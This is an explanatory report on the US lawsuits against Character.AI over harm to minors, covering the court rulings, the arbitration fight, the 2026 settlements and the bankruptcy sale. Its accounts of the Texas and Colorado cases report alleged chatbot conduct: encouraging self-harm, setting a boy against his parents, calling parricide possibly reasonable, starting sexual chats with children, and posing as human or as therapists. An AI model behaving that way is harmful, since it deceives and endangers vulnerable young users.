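# The Texas and Colorado lawsuits against Character.AI and the company's changing safety policy for minors

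## Character.AI, the first lawsuit and the company's defences

Character.AI is an app on which people talk with chatbots that play characters, including fictional figures, celebrities, teachers and therapists. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer, sued the company over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York brought similar suits. The company fought the suits in court while adding safeguards for teenagers, and in November 2025 it closed open-ended chat (unscripted conversation with no fixed end) to users under 18. It later reached settlements and, as it announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), filed for Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure under which a company keeps operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. No court has tried the families' allegations, which remain neither proved nor disproved.

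### How the app works and who built it

Much of the detailed public account of Character.AI comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida that took Garcia's allegations as true for the sake of argument. Anyone can make a character by typing in a name, a description and a "definition", and can share it or keep it private. The replies come from the company's large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. For each message, the model uses the character's definition and the conversation so far to generate a reply in the character's voice. Garcia alleges that even a user-made character depends mainly on the company's programming and training data, and less on what the user wrote.

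The app's design imitates messaging between people. An ellipsis appears while a character "types", replies contain stutters and sounds such as "Uhm", and many characters insisted that they were real people when users asked. The app is free, with a $9.99 monthly tier for faster responses and exclusive content. It had passed ten million downloads by November 2024, and it carried a 12+ age rating on Apple's store until July 2024.

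Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had been engineers at Google, where they developed LaMDA, a conversational language model. They wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. The two men left that November to start Character.AI and launched the app on the web about a year later. In May 2023, Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. On August 2, 2024, the company announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its language model. Google also rehired both founders, along with several key employees. Garcia alleges that the deal left behind "a shell of a company".

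### The Florida suit and the claims that the later suits share

Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and, by his mother's account, became addicted to it within a couple of months. He talked mostly with characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, and the exchanges became romantic and sexual. He quit his basketball team, spent more time alone in his room and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and suspected social media. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, screenshots in the complaint show the chatbot asking Sewell whether he was considering suicide, then replying to his hesitation in a way that seemed to normalise or even encourage the idea. His parents took his phone away on February 23, 2024. Five days later he found it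 and exchanged last messages with the Daenerys character, which asked him to "come home". He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

In December 2024 the two groups representing Garcia, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed a second suit against the company in Texas, the legal scholar Clay Calvert reported in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. The suits share a core of claims, most of them from product liability law. In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff argues that a product's design makes it unreasonably dangerous. Garcia cites the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of age checks, a way to report problems, and a setting to exclude indecent content. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the maker did not tell buyers or parents about a danger it knew or should have known about. Both claims can proceed under strict liability,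 which makes a maker responsible for harm from a defective product without proof that it was careless.

The family must prove more to win on negligence. According to the Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*, a plaintiff must show that the developer owed the user a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused the injury. In the deceptive-practices claim, which rests on state consumer law, Garcia says that the company misled users with characters that claimed to be human, some of which carried labels such as "Psychologist" or "Therapist". She also alleges that Google supplied a component of a defective product and knowingly assisted Character.AI's wrongdoing.

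### The defences and the ruling of May 2025

Character.AI moved to dismiss the Florida suit in January 2025, and Judge Anne Conway ruled on the motion in May. As The Dispatch explained, a court deciding such a motion considers only whether the plaintiff could win if everything she alleges is true, so Conway did not weigh any evidence.

The company led with the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. It argued that users have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source", whether or not chatbots have rights of their own, according to a reply brief quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The company's lawyers cited older suits over suicides blamed on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons & Dragons. "The medium makes no difference," one of them wrote, according to Courthouse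 News. They also compared talking to a character with talking to a computer-controlled figure in a video game, a medium the Supreme Court has held to be protected. The Free Speech Center reported that they warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry.

Garcia replied that the chatbot's outputs had no speaker. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, she argued in her brief that a listener's right derives from a human speaker's, and that none of the people she was suing claimed the chatbot's words as their own. She described the outputs as "probabilistic computations" produced by a system that did not understand them.

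Conway let the company assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. But the company still had to show that the output was speech, and she found that it had offered analogies without explaining "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media moderation. Barrett reasoned that an algorithm written to remove posts with a certain view carries out a human's expressive choice, but that if the owners leave an AI tool to determine what counts as hateful, a human may not have made that choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation "at this stage of the litigation".

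Conway declined to hold that chatbot output is speech, but left the question open. She ruled on a thin argument, before any evidence had been presented, and cited another Florida decision that had refused to dismiss claims in a case's "infancy" when no binding precedent settled the point. The company could have raised the defence again on a fuller record. It also sought an immediate appeal, though a defendant has no automatic right to one after losing a motion to dismiss, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes. The suit later settled without a trial. In any case, a district judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

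FIRE, a free-speech group, calls Conway's analysis cursory, and Calvert argues in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that she got the question wrong. The law professor Jane Bambauer makes the sharpest criticism in Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. She argues that words composed to answer a listener's question are about as expressive as a product can be, and that Conway herself used the word "expression" for chatbot output a few pages later. This criticism is fair, but it would not by itself have ended the suit, because a missing age check is not speech that anyone has a right to hear. The defence would need a broader theory to cover design as well. Barthold (2026) offers one in *AI + 1A*, arguing that choosing training data, setting a model's objectives and shaping its guardrails are editorial decisions that the First Amendment protects. If courts accept that, much of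 what Garcia calls defective design becomes protected too.

The company next argued that its app is a service, so product liability does not apply. Florida's strict liability rule covers only products, and the legal treatise behind it gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words or images as products. Garcia answered that an app can be partly a service and still have many features of a product. Conway partly agreed, relying on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The trial court in that case had treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app and not from any idea in it. Conway held that Character.AI is likewise a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within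 the app".

Age checks clearly fall on the product side of the line, and the content of a love scene on the expression side. The human mannerisms central to Garcia's case are harder to classify, because she alleges that the company designed them, yet they reach the user as words. Conway did not have to classify them. Other courts may draw the line elsewhere. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), courts have typically viewed software as a service, and it is unclear whether they will extend strict product liability to language models.

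The motions addressed causation, or whether the chats legally caused the death, mostly through arguments about duty and failure to warn. The defendants said they owed Sewell no duty because Florida law holds one party liable for another's suicide only in special relationships, such as a hospital's custody of a patient. They also argued that nothing showed a warning would have helped, because Garcia had not alleged that she habitually monitored her son's technology or read warnings. Garcia answered that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk, and that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known of the dangers. Conway found no support for treating control over an app as custody of its user, but she found that the foreseeable risk created a duty. She also knew of no authority requiring a parent to plead a history of heeding warnings.

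None of that proves the app caused Sewell's death. A trial would have had to separate the app's effect from everything else in his life. The negligence and wrongful-death claims in chatbot cases will probably depend on this question of cause, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* also concludes. James Gatto, a lawyer interviewed by the ABA Journal, raised the open questions: "Was it a user issue? Were there safeguards?"

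A Google spokesman told the journal that the two companies are separate and unrelated and that Google never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model. In court, Google described itself as an investor and a provider of services. Garcia answered that the model was "invented and initially built at Google" and could not have run without Google's chips. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let both theories against Google proceed. Conway wrote that supplying technology similar to LaMDA would not have been enough, but Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and taken a substantial part in building its models into the app. Knowing assistance requires actual knowledge, and the employees' old warnings about LaMDA could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. Conway also distinguished the case from one in which the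 Supreme Court had cleared Twitter of aiding terrorists who used its site like everyone else, because Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character.AI's needs.

Character.AI did not try to get the Florida suit dismissed under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. Garcia had argued in advance that the law did not apply, but it is not among the defendants' grounds for dismissal in Conway's 49-page ruling. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* notes that whether Section 230 covers chatbot output remains unsettled. The question is difficult because a user may write a character's definition, but the company's own model writes the character's lines. In the Texas suit, the company relied instead on an arbitration clause in its user agreement.

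Conway permanently dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact for that claim, and the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell, not at his mother, who was not present. She also dismissed Google's parent, Alphabet, at Garcia's request. The founders had argued that a Florida court had no power over them. Conway refused to dismiss them from the case but let them raise the argument again after 90 days, once Garcia had gathered evidence on it. She allowed the product, negligence and deceptive-practices claims to proceed, along with a claim that the defendants had unjustly profited from Sewell's subscription fees and personal data. Conway noted gaps in the remaining claims, including that Garcia had never specifically alleged that her son believed the therapist characters to be licensed.

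### Whether strict liability suits AI

The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) described the core issue as whether the language model is a defective product. The underlying policy dispute is whether AI companies should have to pay for harm without proof that they were careless.

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence is a better standard for general-purpose AI models, partly because it accounts for benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a model earns its maker 10, benefits everyone else by 50 and causes 20 in harm, leaving society better off by 40. A maker that had to pay for all the harm would lose money and keep the model off the market. Under negligence, the maker pays only if it skipped a precaution that was worth taking, so it can take those precautions and still offer the model. Others worry more about who would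 decide, including Kevin Frazier, whose *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that judges and state legislators lack the tools to make AI liability consistent or fair.

To find a company negligent, a court must decide what a reasonable developer would have done. The Institute for Law & AI, in the best reply to Frazier, doubts that this inquiry can manage the most serious risks of AI. It argues that liability uses market incentives to draw on private expertise, and does not require society to agree first on how large the risks are. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, adds that consumers have little financial reason to avoid risky AI products, because their health insurers do not charge them more for using one. But Logue's examples are self-driving cars, medical AI and robots, and the argument is harder to apply to a death after months of conversation.

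The case against strict liability looks weaker for companion apps than for AI in general. Ramakrishnan's argument depends on large benefits for people who are not customers, and a role-playing chatbot sold to teenagers has fewer of those than a model that helps with medicine or engineering. Gordon-Tapiero's *A Liability Framework for AI Companions* proposes applying products liability to companions in particular, because companies build them to maximise profit and gather data while the most vulnerable users suffer the worst harm. Strict liability may also differ less from negligence than the labels suggest. Dean Ball, who fears that tort suits could stall the software industry, points out in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that courts now often decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which comes close to asking whether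 the maker took reasonable care.

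## The Texas suit and the fight over arbitration

Two mothers, known in the court papers as A.F. and A.R., filed the Texas suit, *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas on December 9, 2024. They sued on behalf of a 17-year-old boy, J.F., and an 11-year-old girl, B.R., both of whom survived. The defendants and most of the claims match those in the Florida suit, but the Texas families also asked the court to take the app offline. Character.AI responded by invoking the arbitration clause in its user agreement, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The two sides spent much of 2025 arguing over who should hear the case.

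### What J.F.'s parents allege

J.F. is autistic and lives in Upshur County, in East Texas. The two groups that represented Megan Garcia in Florida set out his parents' account in the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024). His parents describe a kind boy who had never been violent or harmed himself. He had struggled at school shortly before the pandemic, then thrived when they taught him at home. They allowed no social media, limited his screen time and set Apple's parental controls to block apps rated above 12+. Character.AI was rated 12+ when J.F. downloaded it at 15, in about April 2023, so he did not need their permission, and they did not know he had it.

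Over the next few months he almost stopped talking, hid in his room and lost 20 pounds. He had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house, and he raged at his parents about screen time. That fall he asked to return to public school, but they thought he had become too aggressive to be safe around other students. A psychologist and other therapists could not explain the change. In September A.F. took his phone and searched his texts, emails and notes, but found nothing. When she took it again in late October, he punched, kicked and bit her. Around November 4 she took it while he slept, found a message urging a younger sibling to download Character.AI, and opened the app for the first time.

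According to the parents, a character named Shonie brought up self-harm unprompted. It told J.F. that it had hurt itself when it was sad, that "it felt good for a moment", and that it was confiding in him out of love. J.F. later began to harm himself and told his mother that the app had taught him how. Another character blamed his parents for his injuries. When he said he planned to show them the injuries so they could help, a character replied that they did not "sound like the type of people to care", and J.F. agreed.

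On screen time, the characters often criticized J.F.'s parents more harshly than he did. When he wrote that they were overprotective "to a degree", one character replied that they were "way too protective and won't let you grow up". Another called it "awful" that they took his phone at night. A character modelled on the singer Billie Eilish told him to "just do something about it", and one presented as a psychologist suggested that his parents had stolen his childhood. Others cited Bible passages to argue that Christians were hypocrites, and he stopped going to church. A character playing a family member made a sexual advance and continued after he objected.

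The gravest allegation is that a character presented killing J.F.'s parents as a reasonable response to their limits on his screen time. The lawyers write in their introduction that the character "informed" J.F. that murder was reasonable, but they later write that it suggested killing his parents "might be" reasonable. The wording matters because a remark that seems to excuse violence differs from telling someone to commit it.

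A.F. also found replies that urged J.F. to get help. One character asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and told him to "call a hotline or something" first. Another, Bully Xiao, criticised him for thinking that self-harm would get him attention, though it insulted his mother in another exchange. These replies are evidence that the app did not consistently push him in one direction. But they also support the design-defect claim, because they suggest that a child's safety depended on which character he was talking to. The families argue that the company should have built a default that overrode the character and directed any user who mentioned self-harm to professional help.

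The families blame much of this on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, which they attribute to training that puts too much weight on what users prefer. They also argue that the replies were not a natural result of J.F.'s own conversations. These arguments partly conflict, since a sycophantic model builds on what the user expresses. Distinguishing the resentment J.F. already felt from what the characters added would have required the full chat logs, but the parents captured only a fraction of the conversations, and the company holds the rest.

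### B.R. and the children's privacy claim

B.R. was nine and in third grade when a sixth grader showed her the app at an after-school youth group that her mother ran. B.R. downloaded it, presumably registering as older than she was, and used it for almost two years before A.R. found out in October 2024. A.R. alleges that the characters consistently exposed B.R. to sexualised conversations and that she developed sexualised behaviour too early as a result.

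The account of B.R. is much less detailed than that of J.F. It contains no quoted messages, as Character.AI's lawyers later pointed out. But her age supports a claim under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act that J.F., who was 15, could not make. The act requires online services to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. A.R. says she received no notice and gave no consent. The company could reply that B.R. had probably entered a false age, but the families say both children made clear while using the app that they were minors, including by telling the characters.

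### The request to take the app offline

The Texas families sought damages for past harm and an injunction, a court order that controls what a defendant does in the future. Damages alone would have let the company keep selling the same product. The families asked the court to take Character.AI offline until the company could show that it had fixed the app's defects. The order would have covered adults too, unless the company adopted a reliable way to estimate or check users' ages, known as age assurance. The families also sought warnings to parents, filters on harmful content, limits on the use of children's data, and "algorithmic disgorgement", which generally means deleting models built on data that a company should not have taken.

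The families argued for more than money partly because J.F. still intended to use Character.AI. His parents had locked away his iPad and bought him a phone without apps, but he told them that he would use it at the first chance he got. He could do so at school or on a device they did not know about, and a payment to the family would not prevent that. Still, a shutdown would have been a drastic order on the evidence of two children, and the court never reached the question.

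### The clause J.F. was said to have accepted

On March 10, 2025, Character.AI asked the court to send each child's claims to individual arbitration and to pause the lawsuit. A.F. later attached the motion to her written Senate statement, *Testimony of A.F.* (2025). According to the motion, J.F. created an account on July 1, 2023, and had to tick a box accepting the terms of service. B.R. created hers on August 19, 2024, by pressing a button beside a notice that this meant agreeing to the terms. The terms required arbitration of all disputes that "have arisen or may arise" and waived the right to a judge or jury. Google and the founders asked for arbitration under the same terms, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025).

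The company's dates conflict with the families'. It says that its mobile app launched on May 23, 2023, too late for a download in April, and that B.R.'s account was only about two months old when her mother discovered it. The company acknowledged that the children might have used the service before creating these accounts, or had other accounts. The discrepancy may not matter much for J.F., since his parents say he was happy at home until around that summer. For B.R., the company's dates give about two months of documented use, while her family's give almost two years.

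The parents had anticipated the arbitration clause. In the complaint, they stated that they had never agreed to anything themselves, and they disowned any agreement their children had made, on the children's behalf. A contract with a minor is generally "voidable," meaning that it stands unless the minor disowns, or "disaffirms," it. The families stressed that J.F. was disaffirming while still a minor. But a minor may not keep a contract's benefits while rejecting its obligations, a limit the company drew from *Dairyland v. Roman*, a 1973 Texas Supreme Court case.

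Character.AI's main argument was that the judge should not consider any of this. Its terms also contained a delegation clause, which left "all issues" to the arbitrator, including whether the arbitration agreement could be enforced. The company argued that under federal law, a court checks that an agreement exists and contains such a clause, and the arbitrator decides the rest unless the plaintiff attacks the delegation clause specifically. The families had instead disowned their children's agreements as a whole. Two federal appeals courts had already treated youth as a defence for the arbitrator to decide, in cases against Snap and the online marketplace StockX. Under this reasoning, families must go before an arbitrator whose authority comes from a contract to argue that the contract does not bind their child.

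The company argued that, if the judge did reach the question, the children had already taken the benefits of the contract by using the app and meant to keep using it. Someone had accessed B.R.'s account on December 31, 2024, three weeks after the suit began. For J.F., the lawyers relied on his statement that he would return at the first chance, which his parents had used to show that money would not protect him. That evidence is weaker because it shows only that he wanted to use the app, and his parents said he wanted it because he was addicted. The company answered that addiction was for the arbitrator to assess and would not change the rule.

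In September 2025, a court in the same federal district refused to order arbitration in *Bishop v. SZ DJI*. *Arbitration in the Fifth* (Volker, 2025) uses the case to illustrate how difficult it is to enforce click-to-accept agreements when a minor downloads an app.

Magistrate Judge Roy Payne granted the requests of Character.AI, the founders and Google to arbitrate in April 2025. His brief order gave no explanation beyond "reasons orally assigned", according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025). The written order does not show whether he thought the children could disown the contract or left that question to the arbitrator. A refusal could also have delayed the case, because federal law lets a company appeal at once when a judge denies arbitration, and the trial court must wait for the result. A.F. later said the company had made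 clear that, without arbitration, her family would be "stuck in appeals for years".

### A.F.'s testimony and the return to court

A.F. spoke publicly for the first time on September 16, 2025, before a Senate subcommittee. She appears as "Jane Doe" in the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). By the time she testified, J.F. was in a residential treatment centre and needed constant monitoring. A.F. told the senators that when the family described the chats to a psychologist, the psychologist replied that a chatbot "isn't real".

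She complained that the company had forced the family into arbitration under a contract that J.F. supposedly signed at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. She said the company then refused to take part when she began an arbitration to try to void the contract. She also said it made her son sit for a deposition, or questioning under oath, while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of the team treating him.

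A.F.'s prepared statement described a limit in the terms of service on what the company could owe. But at the hearing, when the subcommittee's chair, Josh Hawley, asked whether the company had "offered you 100 bucks", she said that was correct. A cap is not a settlement offer, though this one could have left the family with almost nothing if an arbitrator had enforced it. Character.AI's lawyers did not rely on the cap in their motion to compel arbitration.

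No company representative testified at the hearing, although Hawley said he had invited the companies. Six months earlier, Character.AI had argued in court that it "cares deeply about the well-being of its users" and that the families' claims had no legal merit. This response to the lawsuit did not address what A.F. said about the deposition.

About two weeks after the hearing, one of the two families told the court that it had won a partial award from an arbitrator and asked to resume its case, as Mealey's reported in *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay On Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). After the arbitrator found that one child's claims fell outside the arbitration provision, a magistrate judge lifted the stay, or pause, on those claims in October, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

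The child was probably J.F., because A.F. had testified that she filed an arbitration to void his contract, but Mealey's summaries did not name the child. They also did not give the arbitrator's reason, which would have affected whether the $100 cap still applied. If the arbitrator accepted that the child had disowned the whole contract, the cap would have been void too. If the arbitrator found only that the arbitration clause did not cover these claims, perhaps because of when the child used the app, the company could still have tried to invoke the cap in court.

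Either way, the finding settled only where one child's claims belonged. The case had been back in open court for less than three months when Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, in January 2026, according to Law360's page on *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc.*

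## The Colorado suit over Juliana Peralta, the settlements and the bankruptcy

The settlement that ended the Texas case also covered three newer suits. On September 16, 2025, the day A.F. testified in the Senate, the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) announced that it had sued Character.AI, its founders, Google and Alphabet on behalf of two families in Colorado and one in New York. One of the Colorado suits concerns Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle less than four months after the announcement. In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, which started a new dispute over the private chats of millions of users.

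### Juliana Peralta and the character Hero

Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta filed *Montoya v. Character Technologies* in the federal court in Denver. Their daughter Juliana, who lived in Thornton, Colorado, died on November 8, 2023, after chatting on the app for about three months. She died more than three months before Sewell Setzer, whose mother sued first.

Montoya gave her account in CBS News' *Colorado family sues AI chatbot company after daughter's suicide*. Juliana was an eighth grader who drew, played music and belonged to the National Junior Honor Society. In her last months she grew quieter and moodier and spent more time on her phone. Montoya thought Juliana was texting friends and that the change was part of growing up. She did not know that Juliana used Character.AI, and the family says it found the explanation on her phone after she died.

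Juliana talked most with a character named Hero. Her mother says Juliana told it that she wanted to die, that she could not keep going and that she was crying herself to sleep. Hero responded with what Montoya calls a pep talk, telling her not to talk like that and that it cared about her and would always be there. The family's lawyers say that Juliana told the app several times that she planned to take her life, and that it never intervened or directed her to help. They also say that characters drew her into sexually explicit conversations, and that she withdrew from her family and friends as she came to rely on the characters. Montoya says the characters started the sexual conversations.

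These allegations differ from those in the Florida and Texas suits, in which the families say that characters encouraged a child to harm himself or others. Hero, as Montoya describes it, tried to talk Juliana out of her despair, but nothing else happened. "It was no different than her telling the wall," Montoya told CBS News. A friend who heard the same things could have told a parent or a teacher. This part of the family's case therefore depends less on Hero's words than on the app's lack of a way to alert an adult, which is harder for the company to defend as protected speech. The sexual conversations are a separate alleged harm, and the family could have pursued that claim even if a jury had found that the app did not cause Juliana's death.

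### Whether the app caused her death

Complete chat logs would show what Juliana wrote and when, who began the sexual exchanges, whether any message about getting help appeared, and how often she spoke of suicide. Montoya's estimate of "what I presume is daily" is partly a guess. Repeated statements of intent would support the argument that the company could have foreseen the danger, because its system was processing the messages.

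The chat logs could not show how Juliana would have fared without the app. Montoya attributes the sharp decline in her daughter's mental health to Character.AI and says she would "like to think" that Juliana would otherwise have kept turning to her for help. But a child who is already in distress may also turn to a chatbot, and those chats could look much the same. To distinguish between these explanations, a court would have needed evidence from outside the app, such as school and medical records, messages to friends and accounts of how Juliana was doing before she downloaded it.

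The lawyers also point to her journal, where investigators found the words "I will shift", the same phrase Sewell had written. The lawyers infer that both children believed they could move into the world of their characters. But teenagers on social media were already using "shifting" to mean entering a fictional reality, so each child could have picked up the phrase there.

It would be easier to prove the narrower claim that a working safeguard would have given Juliana a better chance of surviving, whatever had made her suicidal. Even that would depend on the safeguard, because an alert to a parent or a trained person is harder to ignore than an automatic message with a hotline number, which a child can dismiss. Montoya wants the company to bring in a human whenever a user mentions suicide. The family's lead lawyer, Matthew Bergman, said the first demand was to shut the platform down until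 it was safe for children.

Character.AI offered the family its sympathy and said that it invested "tremendous resources" in safety, including self-harm resources and features for minors, and that ConnectSafely, an online safety organisation, reviewed new features before release. By September 2025 the app displayed a "help is available" message when a user typed words associated with suicide. The company was describing the app nearly two years after Juliana died, and said little about what she would have seen in the fall of 2023. Under federal rules of evidence, the family generally could not have used safety measures adopted after her death to prove that the earlier app was defective, though they could have used them to show that such measures were feasible if the company disputed that.

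### The two companion suits

The second Colorado suit concerns "T.S.", a 13-year-old girl from Larimer County who needed a smartphone for apps that manage a serious medical condition. Her parents used Google's Family Link to block internet and app access, and they vetted every app she asked for. In August 2025 they discovered that she had been using Character.AI. The Social Media Victims Law Center says that characters had obscene conversations with her that left her isolated and confused. Her parents took far more precautions than most, so her case makes it harder to argue that supervision at home is enough. They discovered her use after the company had begun adding safeguards for teenagers, although she may have started using the app before then.

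"Nina", a 15-year-old from Saratoga County, New York, liked writing stories, and her mother believed the characters were meant to help with creative writing. According to the lawyers, the characters engaged Nina in explicit role play and manipulated her emotions, and she pulled away from her family and friends. In December 2024 her mother read about Sewell's death and permanently blocked the app. Nina then attempted suicide, leaving a note that said "those ai bots made me feel loved". She survived, and the lawyers say she has recovered and does not want to use the app again.

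The note is better evidence of attachment than most of what the other families have, because Nina wrote it herself and named the chatbots. The timing of her crisis is harder to interpret. The lawyers can argue that the app had made her so dependent that losing it put her in danger, while the company could answer that the crisis followed her mother's decision to remove the app. Both accounts could be true, and both suggest that suddenly cutting off a heavily attached child is itself risky.

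Nina's mother also sued Google over the app's age rating in the Play store. Her lawyers call the rating fraudulent because it presented the app as suitable for children as young as 13. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) quotes one of the three complaints as saying that the defendants "slapped a safe for kids rating on it". This claim concerns what Google told parents in its own store, so it does not depend on whether Google helped to build the model, which was the disputed point in Florida. Google could reply that it relied on the developer's description of the app, and the family would have to show that the rating was false and that Nina's mother had relied on it.

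### The settlements of January 2026

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York suits. The parties have not disclosed how much the families will receive, how the two companies divided the cost, or whether Character.AI promised any further changes to the app. The company had already closed open-ended chat to minors, which met part of what the families had asked the courts to order.

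Both sides had reasons to avoid a trial. The families would have faced years of appeals and more questioning of children who were still unwell. The companies would have had to hand over internal documents and let a jury read the chats. The timing also turned out to matter for the families, because anyone who won a verdict against Character.AI late in 2026 would have had to collect from a bankrupt company, although Google could still have paid its own share.

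The settlements ended the claims before a judge or jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused any child's injury or death. No appeals court reviewed Judge Conway's ruling in the Florida suit, so other judges remain free to reject it.

### Suits by states and other families

Kentucky was the first of the states that sued in 2026. Its attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed the Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026) in Franklin Circuit Court, a state court, in January. The complaint names the company and its two founders as defendants, but not Google. A state sues in its own name to enforce its laws, so it is not bound by an arbitration clause that a child accepted, and a settlement with one family does not end its case.

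In early December, The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that the company still faced private suits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to suicide and self-harm, along with investigations by US states and foreign regulators.

A Chapter 11 filing automatically pauses most private suits against the company, though usually not against other defendants. A state can generally keep enforcing its consumer protection laws, but it cannot collect money from the company outside the bankruptcy.

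### Why the company filed for Chapter 11

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind down the app if it couldn't find a buyer to keep it running.

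A sworn declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams, gives more detail. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports the revenue and losses, and *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) repeats the cost figures published by the news site 404 Media. The 2026 cost figures below are averages of eight-month totals.

| Item | Amount per month |
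|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | about $7 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | about $2.5 million |
| Subscription revenue, August 2026 | $2.8 million |
| Advertising revenue, August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Operating loss, August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Character.AI's best monthly revenue, $5.3 million, did not cover its computing bill. With salaries included, the shortfall was about $4 million a month, and the rest of the loss came from legal bills, marketing and other costs. The company had already cut its computing costs by moving to cheaper chips and adapting openly available models instead of developing its own. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company said the business would have been unsustainable even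 without its legal problems.

The lawsuits probably did more damage by making it harder to raise money. They did not cause the company's losses of $8 million a month, but it needed investors to cover those losses, and according to Rijo, Adams said that lawsuits and regulators had put investors off. Many employees also left because they doubted that the company would last.

Before the filing, Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Disney had already hired the company's previous chief executive and planned to hire most of the staff. Like Google in 2024, Disney wanted a licence and staff but not the app, so Character.AI had to find another buyer for it.

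### What a "free and clear" sale means for people with claims

In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". Bankruptcy courts can approve such sales because buyers pay more for a business that comes without its old debts and lawsuits. People with claims against the old company must then seek payment from the money the sale brings in.

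The main bidder for the app was a new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. Its contract, signed on November 16, required a court order finding that it had no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closed, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Suppose chats in 2025 harmed a child whose parents have not yet sued. Under such an order, the parents could not sue the new owner over those chats, even though it would run the same app under the same name. They could still file a claim in the bankruptcy, or sue Google or the founders if they had a case against either.

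A claim in the bankruptcy might not pay much. The winning bids in December included $24.7 million in cash for the app and $20 million from Disney, about $45 million in total. That is less than the company's reported debts, and the lawyers and advisers who run the bankruptcy are among the first to be paid. But the buyer would take over some liabilities, leaving fewer creditors to share the money.

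A broad order may not bar every later suit. The new General Motors bought the old company's assets free and clear in 2009, but in 2016 a federal appeals court in New York let some drivers sue it over a faulty ignition switch. The old company knew about the defect but had not properly notified those drivers of the sale. That decision does not bind courts in Delaware, but families who never learned of Character.AI's sale could make a similar argument.

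### The dispute over users' chats

Forty state attorneys general intervened within two days of the filing with a notice asking for protections for children and consumers in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). They said that characters had posed as licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexualised and violent conduct, and encouraged children to hide content from their parents. The company's draft sale contract in early November included none of the nine conditions the states had set, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

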